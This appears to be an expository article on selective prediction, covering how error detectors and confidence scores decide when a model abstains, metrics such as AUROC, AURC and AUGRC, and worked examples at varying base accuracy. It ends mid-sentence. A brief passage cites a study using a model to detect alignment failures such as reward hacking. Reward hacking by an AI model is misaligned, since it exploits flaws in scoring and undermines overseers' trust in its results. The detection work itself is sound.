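# Selective prediction: how the usefulness of an error detector changes as the underlying model becomes less accurate

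## What is selective prediction, and what does an error detector do in it?

In selective prediction, a system uses a predictive model to answer some inputs and abstains on the rest. A classifier that sorts scans into benign and malignant, or a language model that answers questions, ordinarily produces an output for every input, including those on which it does little better than guess. A selective predictor scores each answer, ideally higher the more likely the answer is to be correct, and gives only the answers that score high enough. Otherwise it returns "don't know", and the case goes to a person or a more expensive model, or is left unanswered.

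Discarding an answer makes sense when a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the examples of a diagnostic model that passes an unclear tumour to a radiologist, a car that slows down in fog, and a lender's model that leaves borderline applications to an analyst. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for language models in finance, healthcare and law. It adds that standard training and testing require these models to answer every question, which encourages confident mistakes.

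Abstaining only changes the proportion of right and wrong answers among those the system gives; it cannot correct a wrong answer. Because real scores are imperfect, it also withholds some right answers.

### The quantities

A detector is any score that ranks a model's answers by how likely they are to be correct. Confidence is a detector computed from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the class it chose. A monitor is a detector that uses more than those probabilities, such as a small classifier whose input is the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers its layers compute). Either one becomes a gate when someone sets a threshold and the system gives the answers that score at or above it and withholds the rest.

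Base accuracy, *a*, is the share of inputs that the model answers correctly when it never abstains. Coverage, *c*, is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective accuracy, *S*, is the share of those answers that are correct. Many papers instead report selective risk, which is 1 − *S* when every error counts the same.

The gate itself has two acceptance rates. It lets through a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and a useful gate has *t* well above *f*. Coverage and selective accuracy then follow:

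*c* = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

*S* = *a*·*t* / *c*

The first line adds the correct and wrong answers that pass. The second gives the fraction of that total that is correct. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the wrong answers that pass "silent" failures in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, because nothing alerts the user to them.

### Ten answers, worked by hand

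Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, so *a* is 60%. A detector gives each answer a score. The table lists the answers from highest score to lowest, and each row shows the result of lowering the threshold just enough to accept one more answer.

| Threshold | Answer admitted | Coverage | Selective accuracy | *t* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | right | 10% | 100% | 1/6 | 0 |
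| 0.93 | right | 20% | 100% | 2/6 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 30% | 100% | 3/6 | 0 |
| 0.84 | wrong | 40% | 75% | 3/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.78 | right | 50% | 80% | 4/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.71 | right | 60% | 83% | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 0.62 | wrong | 70% | 71% | 5/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.55 | right | 80% | 75% | 6/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 67% | 6/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 60% | 6/6 | 4/4 |

At a threshold of 0.71, the system answers six questions and gets five right. The formulas give the same results, with coverage of 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.6 and selective accuracy of 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. If the system had dropped four answers at random, selective accuracy would have stayed at 60% on average, so the detector raises selective accuracy by 23 percentage points at this coverage. Another detector must be compared at matched coverage, by counting how many answers are right when it also lets six through.

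Selective accuracy can rise as well as fall as coverage grows. Here, one wrong answer with a high score lowers it to 75%, and two right ones raise it again. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a common rule for choosing the threshold, which is to fix the highest tolerable error rate and then maximise coverage (the older alternative penalises each error and each abstention). With a tolerance of 20%, the rule gives a threshold of 0.71. Someone who lowered the threshold step by step and stopped at the first breach would have chosen 0.90 and got half the coverage.

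### What detectors read

The detectors that need the least computation use the model's output probabilities. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs, called logits, into positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of these numbers is the standard confidence score. Another score is the gap between the two largest logits, which Heng and Soh (2025) found generally did better in *Know When to Abstain*.

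Confidence is harder to measure in language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model produces a new probability distribution at every token (a word or a piece of one), so a confidence score has to combine many distributions into one number. Common choices are the average log-probability of the tokens and the average entropy of the distributions, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Either can be misleading because a model may spread its probability over many wordings of the same correct fact.

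Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem, but it requires several answers to each question. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the generation, and measures how closely the answers match in meaning. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two agreement scores did best overall, though how well any method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before it answered. Most agreement methods need only the model's outputs, so they suit closed models. They cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Kang and colleagues also distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. An agreement score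 of the first kind cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

One can also ask the model how confident it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes prompts that request a number from methods that infer confidence from hedging in the text. Despite its name, stated confidence is a monitor in the sense defined above, because it comes from what the model writes and not from its output probabilities. Agreement among samples is also a monitor, but a borderline one, because repeated sampling partly estimates the output distribution.

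Another kind of detector is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. Training a probe requires access to those activations and a set of past answers marked right or wrong. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) groups probes with other "internal-state" methods, separately from methods that use token probabilities.

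An error detector can also use distances in feature space, where the features are the activations of a late layer. It measures how far a new input lies from the training examples, using either its nearest neighbours or the average of each class. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice for measuring distance to a class average, accounts for how the features vary together. The usual assumption is that the classifier makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs. Heng and Soh instead separated the training examples that the classifier got right from those it got wrong, and scored a new input by how much closer it lay to the first group. This relates more directly to whether the classifier will be wrong, since familiarity doesn't always match how hard an input is to classify.

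Finally, a second model can verify the answer. This may be another language model, perhaps with a search engine or a database to check the answer against. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also describes a design in which a stand-alone model decides whether to reject an input without considering the predictor. According to the survey, this design appears mainly in work on novel inputs, and only a handful of studies use it for ambiguous ones. Such a detector cannot identify ordinary-looking inputs on which the predictor is weak.

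### Ranking and calibration

The word "confidence" invites people to read scores as probabilities. That reading is accurate only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the answers with a score of 70% are right. Calibration is separate from ranking quality, which is how consistently right answers score above wrong ones. A common summary of ranking quality is the AUROC, the share of possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. In the example, this is 20 of 24 pairs, or 0.83. The scores are less well calibrated, since they average 0.70 but only six of the ten answers are right.

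At a given coverage, the choice of answers depends only on the ranking of their scores. Squaring every score in the table changes 0.96 to 0.92, 0.71 to 0.50 and 0.62 to 0.38 but keeps the order, so the top six answers are the same and five of them are still right. The threshold has to move from 0.71 to about 0.50. Any other rescaling that preserves the order also leaves the choice of answers unchanged.

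Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, and two small examples show why. If six of ten answers are right and the detector gives all ten a score of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated but can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If it instead gives the right answers 0.02 and the wrong ones 0.01, it separates them perfectly, even though the scores make no sense as probabilities. Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold, because with perfectly calibrated scores, accepting only answers that score at least 0.8 keeps the expected error rate among them to 20% at most.

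Heng and Soh use the statistics of hypothesis tests to define the ideal ranking precisely. The best score for an input is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such an input among those the model gets right divided by its probability among those the model gets wrong. Among all gates with a given *t*, a threshold on this ratio yields the lowest *f*, and any order-preserving transformation of the ratio does equally well. They also prove that the top softmax probability reaches this optimum if the classifier is calibrated, which seems to contradict Luo and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because calibration makes a score optimal only for the information it contains. The constant score of 0.6, for example, is calibrated, and nobody could rank the answers better from that constant alone, but somebody with more information could.

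So, as Rabanser argues, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix ranking errors. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, does not always preserve that order. It divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and with more than two classes this can change which of two inputs has the higher top probability. It does not change the order of inputs ranked by logit gap.

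### From character recognition to neural networks

An early form of selective prediction appears in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which treated reading blurred or damaged print as a statistical decision in which the machine could also reject a character. Chow sought the system with the lowest expected loss, or the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he worked out how the optimum system's error and rejection rates depend on each other. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are known, but a trained model only has estimates of them.

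El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach. They studied the case in which at least one of the classifiers the learner can choose from is perfectly accurate. If there are finitely many classifiers, the learner can avoid all errors and still answer a guaranteed share of inputs by answering only where every classifier consistent with the training data gives the same output. With infinitely many, this guarantee can fail. For linear classifiers, some distributions force any error-free learner to reject every input. They also noted that this optimal way of deciding when to answer does not come from thresholding a soft score, which was the usual practice and still is.

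In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the approach to deep networks. For an already trained network, they used labelled examples to find a threshold that would hold the error rate among answered inputs below a chosen limit with 99.9% probability, provided that new inputs come from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, their network had a base accuracy of 93.5%. With a limit of 1% and the top softmax probability as the detector, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. By the formulas above, that gate passed roughly 83% of the right answers and 11% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, the error rate at 60% coverage depended heavily on the detector. It was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with a score based on how much the output varied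 when parts of the network were switched off at random.

The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about one image in fifteen before any gate was applied, and many models do far worse on the inputs they receive in use. A less accurate model could make a good detector either more or less useful. Suppose the model in the ten-answer example had got three answers right instead of six. There would be seven errors to catch instead of four, which seems to make a good detector more valuable. But a system that had to answer six questions would get at least three of them wrong, however well it ranked them, because the model had only three right answers.

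## How can detectors be compared fairly when base accuracy differs?

If a model gives only three right answers, no detector can pass more than three right answers. Two detectors can therefore be compared fairly by having both rank the same answers and pass the same number of them. Any difference in selective accuracy then comes from the ranking.

### Comparing at matched coverage

The procedure has five steps.

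1. Run the model once on a set of test questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and score every answer with both detectors.
2. Choose a coverage *c*. For each detector, keep the share *c* of answers with the highest scores.
3. If the cut falls among answers with the same score, count each remaining place at the average accuracy of that tied group.
4. Divide the number of right answers kept by the number of answers kept. This gives *S*₁ for one detector and *S*₂ for the other.
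5. Draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, at random and with replacement, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for both detectors. After a thousand or more draws, the spread of *S*₁ − *S*₂ shows how much the difference depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Statisticians call this a paired bootstrap.

In the ten-answer example, five of the six answers with the highest confidence were right. Suppose a monitor scores the same ten answers as high, medium or low. Four answers score high, and all of them are right. Three score medium, and two of those are right. The other three score low, and all of them are wrong. At 60% coverage, the monitor keeps the four high answers and two of the three medium ones. If those two are picked at random, each is right with probability 2/3, so the monitor keeps 5⅓ right answers on average. Its selective accuracy is 89%, against 83% for confidence.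 A program that took the medium answers in file order would have reported either 83% or 100%, depending on that order.

Some programs for evaluating detectors have handled tied scores badly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes one that treated every tied answer as a separate step, which added random noise, especially where many scores were exactly 0 or 1. Another program had no defined endpoint at low coverage, so the error rate dropped to zero there, which favoured detectors that gave many answers the same top score.

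The size of the difference follows from the formula for selective accuracy, *S* = *a*·*t*/*c*. Both detectors rank the same answers, so *a* is the same for both, and the procedure fixes *c*. Subtracting gives

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *a*(*t*₁ − *t*₂)/*c*

In the example, this is 0.6 × (0.889 − 0.833)/0.6, or 5.6 percentage points. Both gates pass the same number of answers, so every extra right answer replaces a wrong one, and *a*(*t*₁ − *t*₂) also equals (1 − *a*)(*f*₂ − *f*₁).

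*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared two error detectors on an image classifier that was right on 92.92% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One used the entropy of the output probabilities, and the other, a monitor, combined entropy with the top probability and the distance from the average features of the predicted class. At 50% coverage, entropy let through 8 errors and the monitor 34. The counts were 43 and 111 at 70% coverage, 98 and 171 at 80%, and 281 and 286 at 90%. The monitor's 26 extra errors at 50% coverage lowered selective accuracy by only about half a percentage point, because each detector passed 5,000 images.

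Gogulapati also drew 2,000 bootstrap samples and recalculated every detector's AUROC on each. Because the detectors are compared on the same samples, a sample with many hard images tends to lower both AUROCs, and this shared effect largely cancels in the difference. Adding distance lowered the AUROC by 0.042, with a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.049. The interval for the difference between entropy and the top probability included zero.

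A bootstrap interval reflects only the source of random variation that is resampled. Gogulapati trained the classifier once, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) cautions that its intervals describe the sampled videos and not future families of models. *Operadic consistency* (2026), on reasoning failures in language models, instead measured the difference between detectors in each of twelve models and resampled those differences. This comes closer to testing whether a result holds for other models, though twelve is a small sample.

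### Choosing the threshold

The procedure above sets the threshold using the test set itself. That is fine for comparing rankings, but a deployed system has to decide on each input as it arrives, so its designers must choose the threshold beforehand on held-out data. Coverage on new inputs will then differ somewhat from what they planned.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), on biomedical question answering, combines the two approaches. It set a trained detector's threshold on the training questions, applied that threshold unchanged to the test questions, and then evaluated confidence at roughly the coverage the detector reached. It reports coverage beside each accuracy because a detector that passes fewer answers can look better for that reason alone.

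A fair comparison requires matching coverage on the same answers, and using the same numerical threshold everywhere is not a substitute. *Jev-ToM* (2026) applied a confidence cutoff of 0.90 to Jev, a model that returns decisions in fixed formats, on several benchmarks of reasoning about other people's minds. Jev kept about 47% of its answers on both ToMATO and SimpleToM, but 1.8% of the kept answers were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% were wrong on SimpleToM. Coverage happened to match, but the questions differed, so the error rates reflect the benchmarks as well as the detector.

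Held-out data can also guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the error rate among accepted images stays below a target. Gogulapati set the target at 5% and used 1,000 held-out images to calculate an upper confidence limit on that error rate for each of 315 candidate thresholds. With 95% probability, all 315 limits hold at once. For each detector, Gogulapati then chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping the limit under 5%. With entropy, this threshold accepted 846 held-out images, of which 15 were misclassified, an error rate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 4.03%. On the test set, it accepted 84.8% of images with an error rate of 2.05%, while the monitor's threshold accepted 80.6% with an error rate of 2.21%.

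With only 250 held-out images, no rule for the monitor qualified, while the model could still answer 71% of the test images using entropy. The limit is hard to meet with so little data because even a rule with no errors had to accept at least 171 of the 250 images, and a rule with one error had to accept at least 220.

This test fixes the required accuracy and measures coverage, the reverse of the matched-coverage comparison. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) treats the two tests as equivalent readings of one curve. If one detector's curve lies above the other's everywhere, that detector is better on both tests, but the size of its advantage can look very different. *COVER* (2026), a study of sleep-stage classification, reports both. With the same number of predictions accepted, there were 1,467 errors when the classifier's top probability was used to select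 them and 867 when a monitor trained on the classifier's errors was used. At similar error rates, the monitor raised average coverage per subject by 17.3 percentage points.

Sometimes a model does not reach the required accuracy at any coverage. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared 523 classifiers on ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL did not exceed 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM, which was less accurate overall, exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. This failure is likely to be more common when base accuracy is low, so an experiment that lowers accuracy can have no result for the cases it is meant to study. Comparing detectors at matched coverage avoids this problem because it gives a result for every model.

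### Summarising the whole curve

A comparison at one coverage may depend on where the cut happens to fall, so many papers average over all coverages.

The AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs that a detector ranks correctly. It is also the area under the curve of *t*, the share of right answers accepted, against *f*, the share of wrong answers accepted, as the threshold falls. Each rate is calculated within its own group, so the ratio of right to wrong answers does not enter the calculation, and *Operadic consistency* describes the AUROC as independent of base accuracy.

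The AUROC formula does not depend on base accuracy, but when a model becomes less accurate, some of its right answers become wrong, and the AUROC depends on which ones. In the ten-answer example, the AUROC is 0.83. If the model had also got its lowest-scoring right answer wrong, with every score unchanged, the AUROC would rise to 0.92. If it had instead got its highest-scoring answer wrong, the AUROC would fall to 0.64. Base accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

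*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that AUROC comparisons are fair only when the underlying model is the same, and that the measure encourages researchers to make models less accurate. In one of its experiments, turning a classifier's least confident right answers into wrong ones raised the AUROC. Galil and colleagues reply that this doesn't show that AUROC generally rewards low accuracy, because such a change can raise it only if some wrong answer already had higher confidence than a right one. Among their classifiers, accuracy and AUROC rose together within some architectures and moved in opposite directions within others.

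The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, 1 − *S*, against coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is in practice the average of the error rates among the top one, top two, top three answers and so on. Lower is better, and the ten-answer example has an AURC of 0.19. Galil and colleagues show how strongly AURC depends on base accuracy using two imaginary models, one right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Each model gives all its answers the same score, so the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and both models have an AUROC of 0.5. But the first model's error rate is 80% at every coverage and the second's is 20%, so their AURCs are 0.80 and 0.20.

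*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) tried to remove this dependence by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers, which leaves the excess AURC. A perfect ranking includes no errors until coverage *c* reaches the model's accuracy *a*, and then has a risk of 1 − *a*/*c*, so its AURC is (1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that the excess equals the average gap, over all coverages, between selective accuracy and the accuracy ceiling (a perfect detector's selective accuracy). For the two imaginary models, perfect rankings would have AURCs of about 0.48 and 0.02, leaving excesses of 0.32 and 0.18, so the more accurate model still scores better.

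Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, nevertheless call excess AURC comparable across classifiers of different accuracy. The example from Galil and colleagues counts against this claim. The problem doesn't affect comparisons of two detectors ranking the same model's answers, because the perfect-ranking term is identical for both and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It does affect comparisons of the size of that difference between models.

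Traub and colleagues average a different quantity, the share of all inputs that become accepted errors. Withheld answers stay in the denominator. The resulting area, the AUGRC, is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·*a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

Better ranking can reduce only the term that contains the AUROC. Even a perfect ranking leaves the other term, ½(1 − *a*)², so the AUGRC still depends on base accuracy, but in a known way. For the two imaginary models, the AUGRC is 0.40 and 0.10. Subtracting the second term leaves 0.08 for each, and dividing that by *a*(1 − *a*) gives 0.5, which is 1 − AUROC.

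| Question | Measure | 20% accurate | 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well do the scores separate right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| How often is an accepted answer wrong, averaged over coverages? | AURC | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| How much of that would a perfect ranking avoid? | Excess AURC | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| What share of all inputs become accepted errors, averaged over coverages? | AUGRC | 0.40 | 0.10 |
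| How accurate is the system if it must answer half its inputs? | Selective accuracy at 50% coverage | 20% | 80% |
| How much can the system answer with at least 75% accuracy? | Coverage at a required accuracy | 0% | 100% |

The AURC and the AUGRC also differ in the weight they give to confident errors. *UtilityBench* (2026) writes the AURC as a weighted sum, in which a wrong answer ranked *j*-th in confidence among *n* has weight (1/*n*)(1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*n*). Among 10,000 answers, an error in first place counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle, compared with twice as much in the AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that a few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images gave one detector a worse AURC than another, even though the first had a more accurate classifier and a higher AUROC. In their comparison of 13 detectors, switching from AURC to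 AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

Luo and colleagues defend weighting confident errors heavily on the grounds that a system still gives its most confident answers when its threshold is strict. That is a good reason if the system will answer only a small, safe fraction of its inputs. At 80% coverage, an error ranked first by confidence does no more harm than one ranked halfway down, because the system gives both answers. As *UtilityBench* points out, neither measure accounts for some errors being more harmful than others, since both depend only on the order of right and wrong answers.

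No single measure is enough to choose between two whole systems. Galil and colleagues describe two hypothetical stock-market models. One is right 95% of the time but gives every prediction the same confidence score. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its scores perfectly separate right predictions from wrong ones. The 95% model has the better AURC (0.05 against 0.12), and the 40% model has the better AUROC (1 against 0.5). An investor who needs predictions for at most 40% of stocks should use the 40% model, and one who needs them for most stocks should use the 95% model.

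When comparing a monitor with confidence across several base accuracies, it makes most sense to report each detector's AUROC and the difference in selective accuracy at fixed coverages. The AUROCs show whether either detector's ranking gets better or worse as base accuracy changes, and the difference shows how much using the monitor instead of confidence changes the system's accuracy on the inputs it answers.

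### Three meanings of "relative advantage"

A claim that a monitor gains on confidence as accuracy falls can mean three things. If *S*₁ is the monitor's selective accuracy and *S*₂ that of confidence, the advantage might be

- the difference in points, *S*₁ − *S*₂;
- the share of the remaining errors that the monitor removes, (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/(1 − *S*₂);
- the share of the gap to the accuracy ceiling that it closes, (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/(ceiling − *S*₂).

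The choice can change the conclusion, as an invented example at 80% coverage shows.

| | Base accuracy 90% | Base accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Selective accuracy with confidence | 94% | 65% |
| Selective accuracy with the monitor | 97% | 70% |
| Accuracy ceiling | 100% | 75% |
| Advantage in points | 3 | 5 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 50% | 14% |
| Share of the gap to the ceiling closed | 50% | 50% |

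As base accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the monitor's advantage grows in percentage points, shrinks as a share of the errors, and stays the same as a share of the gap between base accuracy and the ceiling. The two shares are equal whenever coverage is no higher than base accuracy, because the ceiling is then 100%.

The same result can also look very different when reported in percentage points than as a share of errors removed. In Gogulapati's experiment, entropy beat the monitor by half a percentage point at 50% coverage, equivalent to removing 76% of the monitor's errors. The share of errors removed probably matters most to someone who bears the consequences, but the number of answers given should be reported with it.

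The video-language framework uses another version, the percentage by which a new score reduces the AURC, which also depends on base accuracy. Even a perfect ranking could reduce the AURC by only 40% for the imaginary model that is right 20% of the time, compared with about 90% for the one that is right 80% of the time. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which used Jev to detect alignment failures in AI systems, avoids some of the confusion by printing the perfect-ranking value beside each AURC, for example 0.019 beside an AURC of 0.102.

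### A comparison of twenty language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 524 items in six areas, such as attention and social cognition, to 20 language models from seven families. For each item, the model also chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. Together these two choices give a confidence score with four levels. (This is stated confidence, and so a monitor.)

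Cacioli had already developed a screen for such scores, modelled on the scales that clinical questionnaires use to identify unreliable respondents. It flags models that keep nearly all their answers, for example, or that withdraw right answers more readily than wrong ones. It classed 14 of the models as Valid, three as Indeterminate and three as Invalid. At 70% coverage, accuracy rose above its base level by an average of 3.1 points for the Valid models and fell by 0.8 for the Invalid ones. That fall was entirely due to DeepSeek-R1, which lost 6.0 points, while the other two Invalid models gained 1.4 and 2.3.

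The screen's ability to predict these gains is unsurprising, since both depend on whether confidence correlates with correctness, and Cacioli measured both on the same items. A stricter test applied the screen to half the items and measured the AUROC on the other half. The difference between Valid and Invalid models shrank but kept its direction in all 1,000 random splits.

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare between these models because their base accuracies differ. At 70% coverage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 4.0 points from a base accuracy of 92.7%, and GPT-5.4 nano gained 4.9 points from 79.6%. A perfect detector would have brought both to 100%, so Sonnet's confidence achieved 55% of the possible gain and nano's only 24%. Sonnet also had the higher AUROC, at 0.717 against 0.565.

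Gemma 3 1B, a small model, had a base accuracy of 60.3% and an AUROC of 0.483, slightly worse than chance, yet its accuracy rose by 12.6 points at 50% coverage. Cacioli calls this a base-rate artefact. Low base accuracy leaves more room for a gain, but it cannot produce one by itself, because a random ranking leaves selective accuracy equal to base accuracy on average.

Tied confidence scores are a more likely explanation. The AUROC counts a tied pair as half right, whereas a list sorted by confidence has to put tied answers in some order, and Cacioli doesn't state which. Interpolating between the accuracies reported for Gemma at different coverages gives an AUROC of about 0.60, well above the reported 0.483. A random order among ties would probably not move accuracy by more than about four points at 50% coverage. The program could have produced the gain if it left tied items in file order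 and the file began with areas where Gemma was more accurate. The same may have happened on a smaller scale with Qwen 80B Think, which gained 3.6 points at 50% coverage with an AUROC of 0.518. The average gains may therefore also depend partly on how the program ordered ties.

Ties cannot explain DeepSeek-R1's results. Its base accuracy was 85.3%, but only 11.3% of its most confident tenth of answers were right. It kept 18.1% of its answers, of which 25.3% were right, and withdrew the rest, of which 98.6% were right. Its AUROC of 0.031 means that wrong answers almost always received higher confidence than right ones. Giving only the answers R1 withdrew would have produced 98.6% accuracy at 82% coverage, higher than any other model in the study achieved at 80% coverage. Cacioli does not establish the cause, but a model that consistently misunderstood the choice between keeping and withdrawing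 answers would produce similar numbers.

Base accuracy did not predict this reversal. Gemma 3 12B, at 85.7%, was almost exactly as accurate as R1, but keeping only the most confident 70% of its answers raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Confidence can also fail on one task and work on others. In *Just Ask Jev*, confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but only 0.355 on social bias, where the most confident 10% of decisions were all wrong.

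### Three ways to lower accuracy in an experiment

To test whether a monitor improves relative to the model's confidence as accuracy falls, an experimenter needs results at several base accuracies. Experimenters usually vary accuracy by using a weaker model, asking harder questions or shifting the input distribution, but each method also changes something else.

A weaker model makes different mistakes and spreads its probabilities differently, and a probe must be retrained on its activations. If the probe's advantage over the model's confidence grows, the cause could be lower accuracy, less informative confidence scores or activations that are easier to classify. The training method also affects how well confidence detects errors. Galil and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model, improved the AUROC of confidence more than the other training methods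 they compared.

Shin and Kim controlled for architecture by comparing two differently fine-tuned versions of the same image model, ViT-B/16. When they combined the top probability with their feature-based monitor, the AUROC rose by 0.42 points for the version with poorer confidence and by 0.08 for the other. Architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. But the two versions were chosen to differ in the quality of their confidence, which does not necessarily change with base accuracy.

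Harder questions lower accuracy without changing the model or any trained probe, but they often differ from easy ones in subject, length or format, and a detector's quality can vary with all of these. In Cacioli's study, the AUROC of Sonnet's confidence ranged from 0.485 on prospective regulation to 0.965 on executive function. If a test mixes simple arithmetic with difficult law, a detector can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising the subject, even if it can't tell a right legal answer from a wrong one. Separate results for each subject would reveal this.

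When inputs shift, as with blurred photographs or scans from a new hospital, the detector may get worse along with the model, because a probe's training answers and a distance score's reference features both come from the old inputs. To test how well the detector performs under the shift, the experimenter therefore has to fix all its settings beforehand. Shin and Kim chose the weight for their combined score on ordinary ImageNet images and kept it for every shifted test. The threshold is an exception when the aim is to compare rankings. The old threshold may no longer give the intended coverage, so the experimenter has to set a new one at matched coverage. A test of a gate in use would keep the old threshold.

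In all three designs, an experimenter can add a control that takes little work, which is to discard right answers at random from the original test until base accuracy equals that of the harder condition. The wrong answers stay the same and the remaining right answers are a random sample of the originals, so each detector's AUROC stays the same on average. Any change in the monitor's advantage on this reduced test therefore comes from base accuracy alone. If the advantage is larger in the harder condition than on the reduced test, the detectors' ranking quality has changed as well.

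## How does the value of the same detector change as accuracy falls?

If a detector's ranking quality stays the same while base accuracy falls, we can calculate how useful the detector is when the model is right 95%, 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Real detectors may also rank better or worse when the model changes, but these calculations leave out that separate effect.

### One gate at four accuracies

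As before, a gate that passes a share *t* of the right answers and *f* of the wrong ones has

*c* = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

*S* = *a*·*t*/*c*

The gain over answering everything is *S* − *a*, or *a*(*t* − *c*)/*c*. Replacing the *c* in the brackets with the first formula turns *t* − *c* into (1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*), so

*S* − *a* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*)/*c*

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) is zero when the model is always right, because there are no errors to withhold, and when it is always wrong, because there are no right answers to keep. It is largest at 50% accuracy. The difference *t* − *f* depends on the gate. In the ten-answer example, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.833 − 0.25)/0.6, which is the gain of 23 percentage points found earlier by counting.

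Dividing *S* by 1 − *S* gives a simpler rule:

*S*/(1 − *S*) = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × (*t*/*f*)

The left side is the odds that an accepted answer is right, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. The gate multiplies the odds by *t*/*f* at every base accuracy. (Doctors use the same rule to work out how much a positive test raises the odds of a disease.)

Suppose a gate passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The odds that an answer is right are then three times as high among the answers it passes as among all answers. The table shows the calculated results if those two rates stay the same while the model gets worse.

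| Base accuracy | Coverage | Odds before the gate | Odds after | Selective accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87% | 19 | 57 | 98.3% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 78% | 4 | 12 | 92.3% | 12.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 3 | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 20% | 42% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 42.9% | 22.9 |

The gain is more than seven times as large at 50% base accuracy as at 95%, although the gate is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The gain peaks at 37% and shrinks as accuracy falls further. In general, a gate that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *k* has its largest gain when base accuracy is 1/(1 + √*k*). A larger *k* therefore moves the peak to a lower accuracy, such as 22% when *k* is 12.

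The gain in points is not a good guide to the system's safety. This gate always withholds 70% of the wrong answers, but a worse model produces more of them. For every 1,000 inputs, the gate lets through 15 wrong answers at a base accuracy of 95%, 150 at 50% and 240 at 20%.

Coverage also halves between the first row and the last. To keep answering the same share of inputs, the system needs a lower threshold as the model gets worse, and the gate then no longer triples the odds.

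### What a better ranking is worth on average

The AUGRC covers every threshold at once, so it shows what a better ranking is worth without singling out one of them. The formula given earlier for it comes from Traub and colleagues, but there is a shorter derivation than theirs. Accepted errors make up (1 − *a*)·*f* of all inputs. Averaging over coverage means integrating this quantity as *c* goes from 0 to 1. When the threshold drops slightly, coverage grows by

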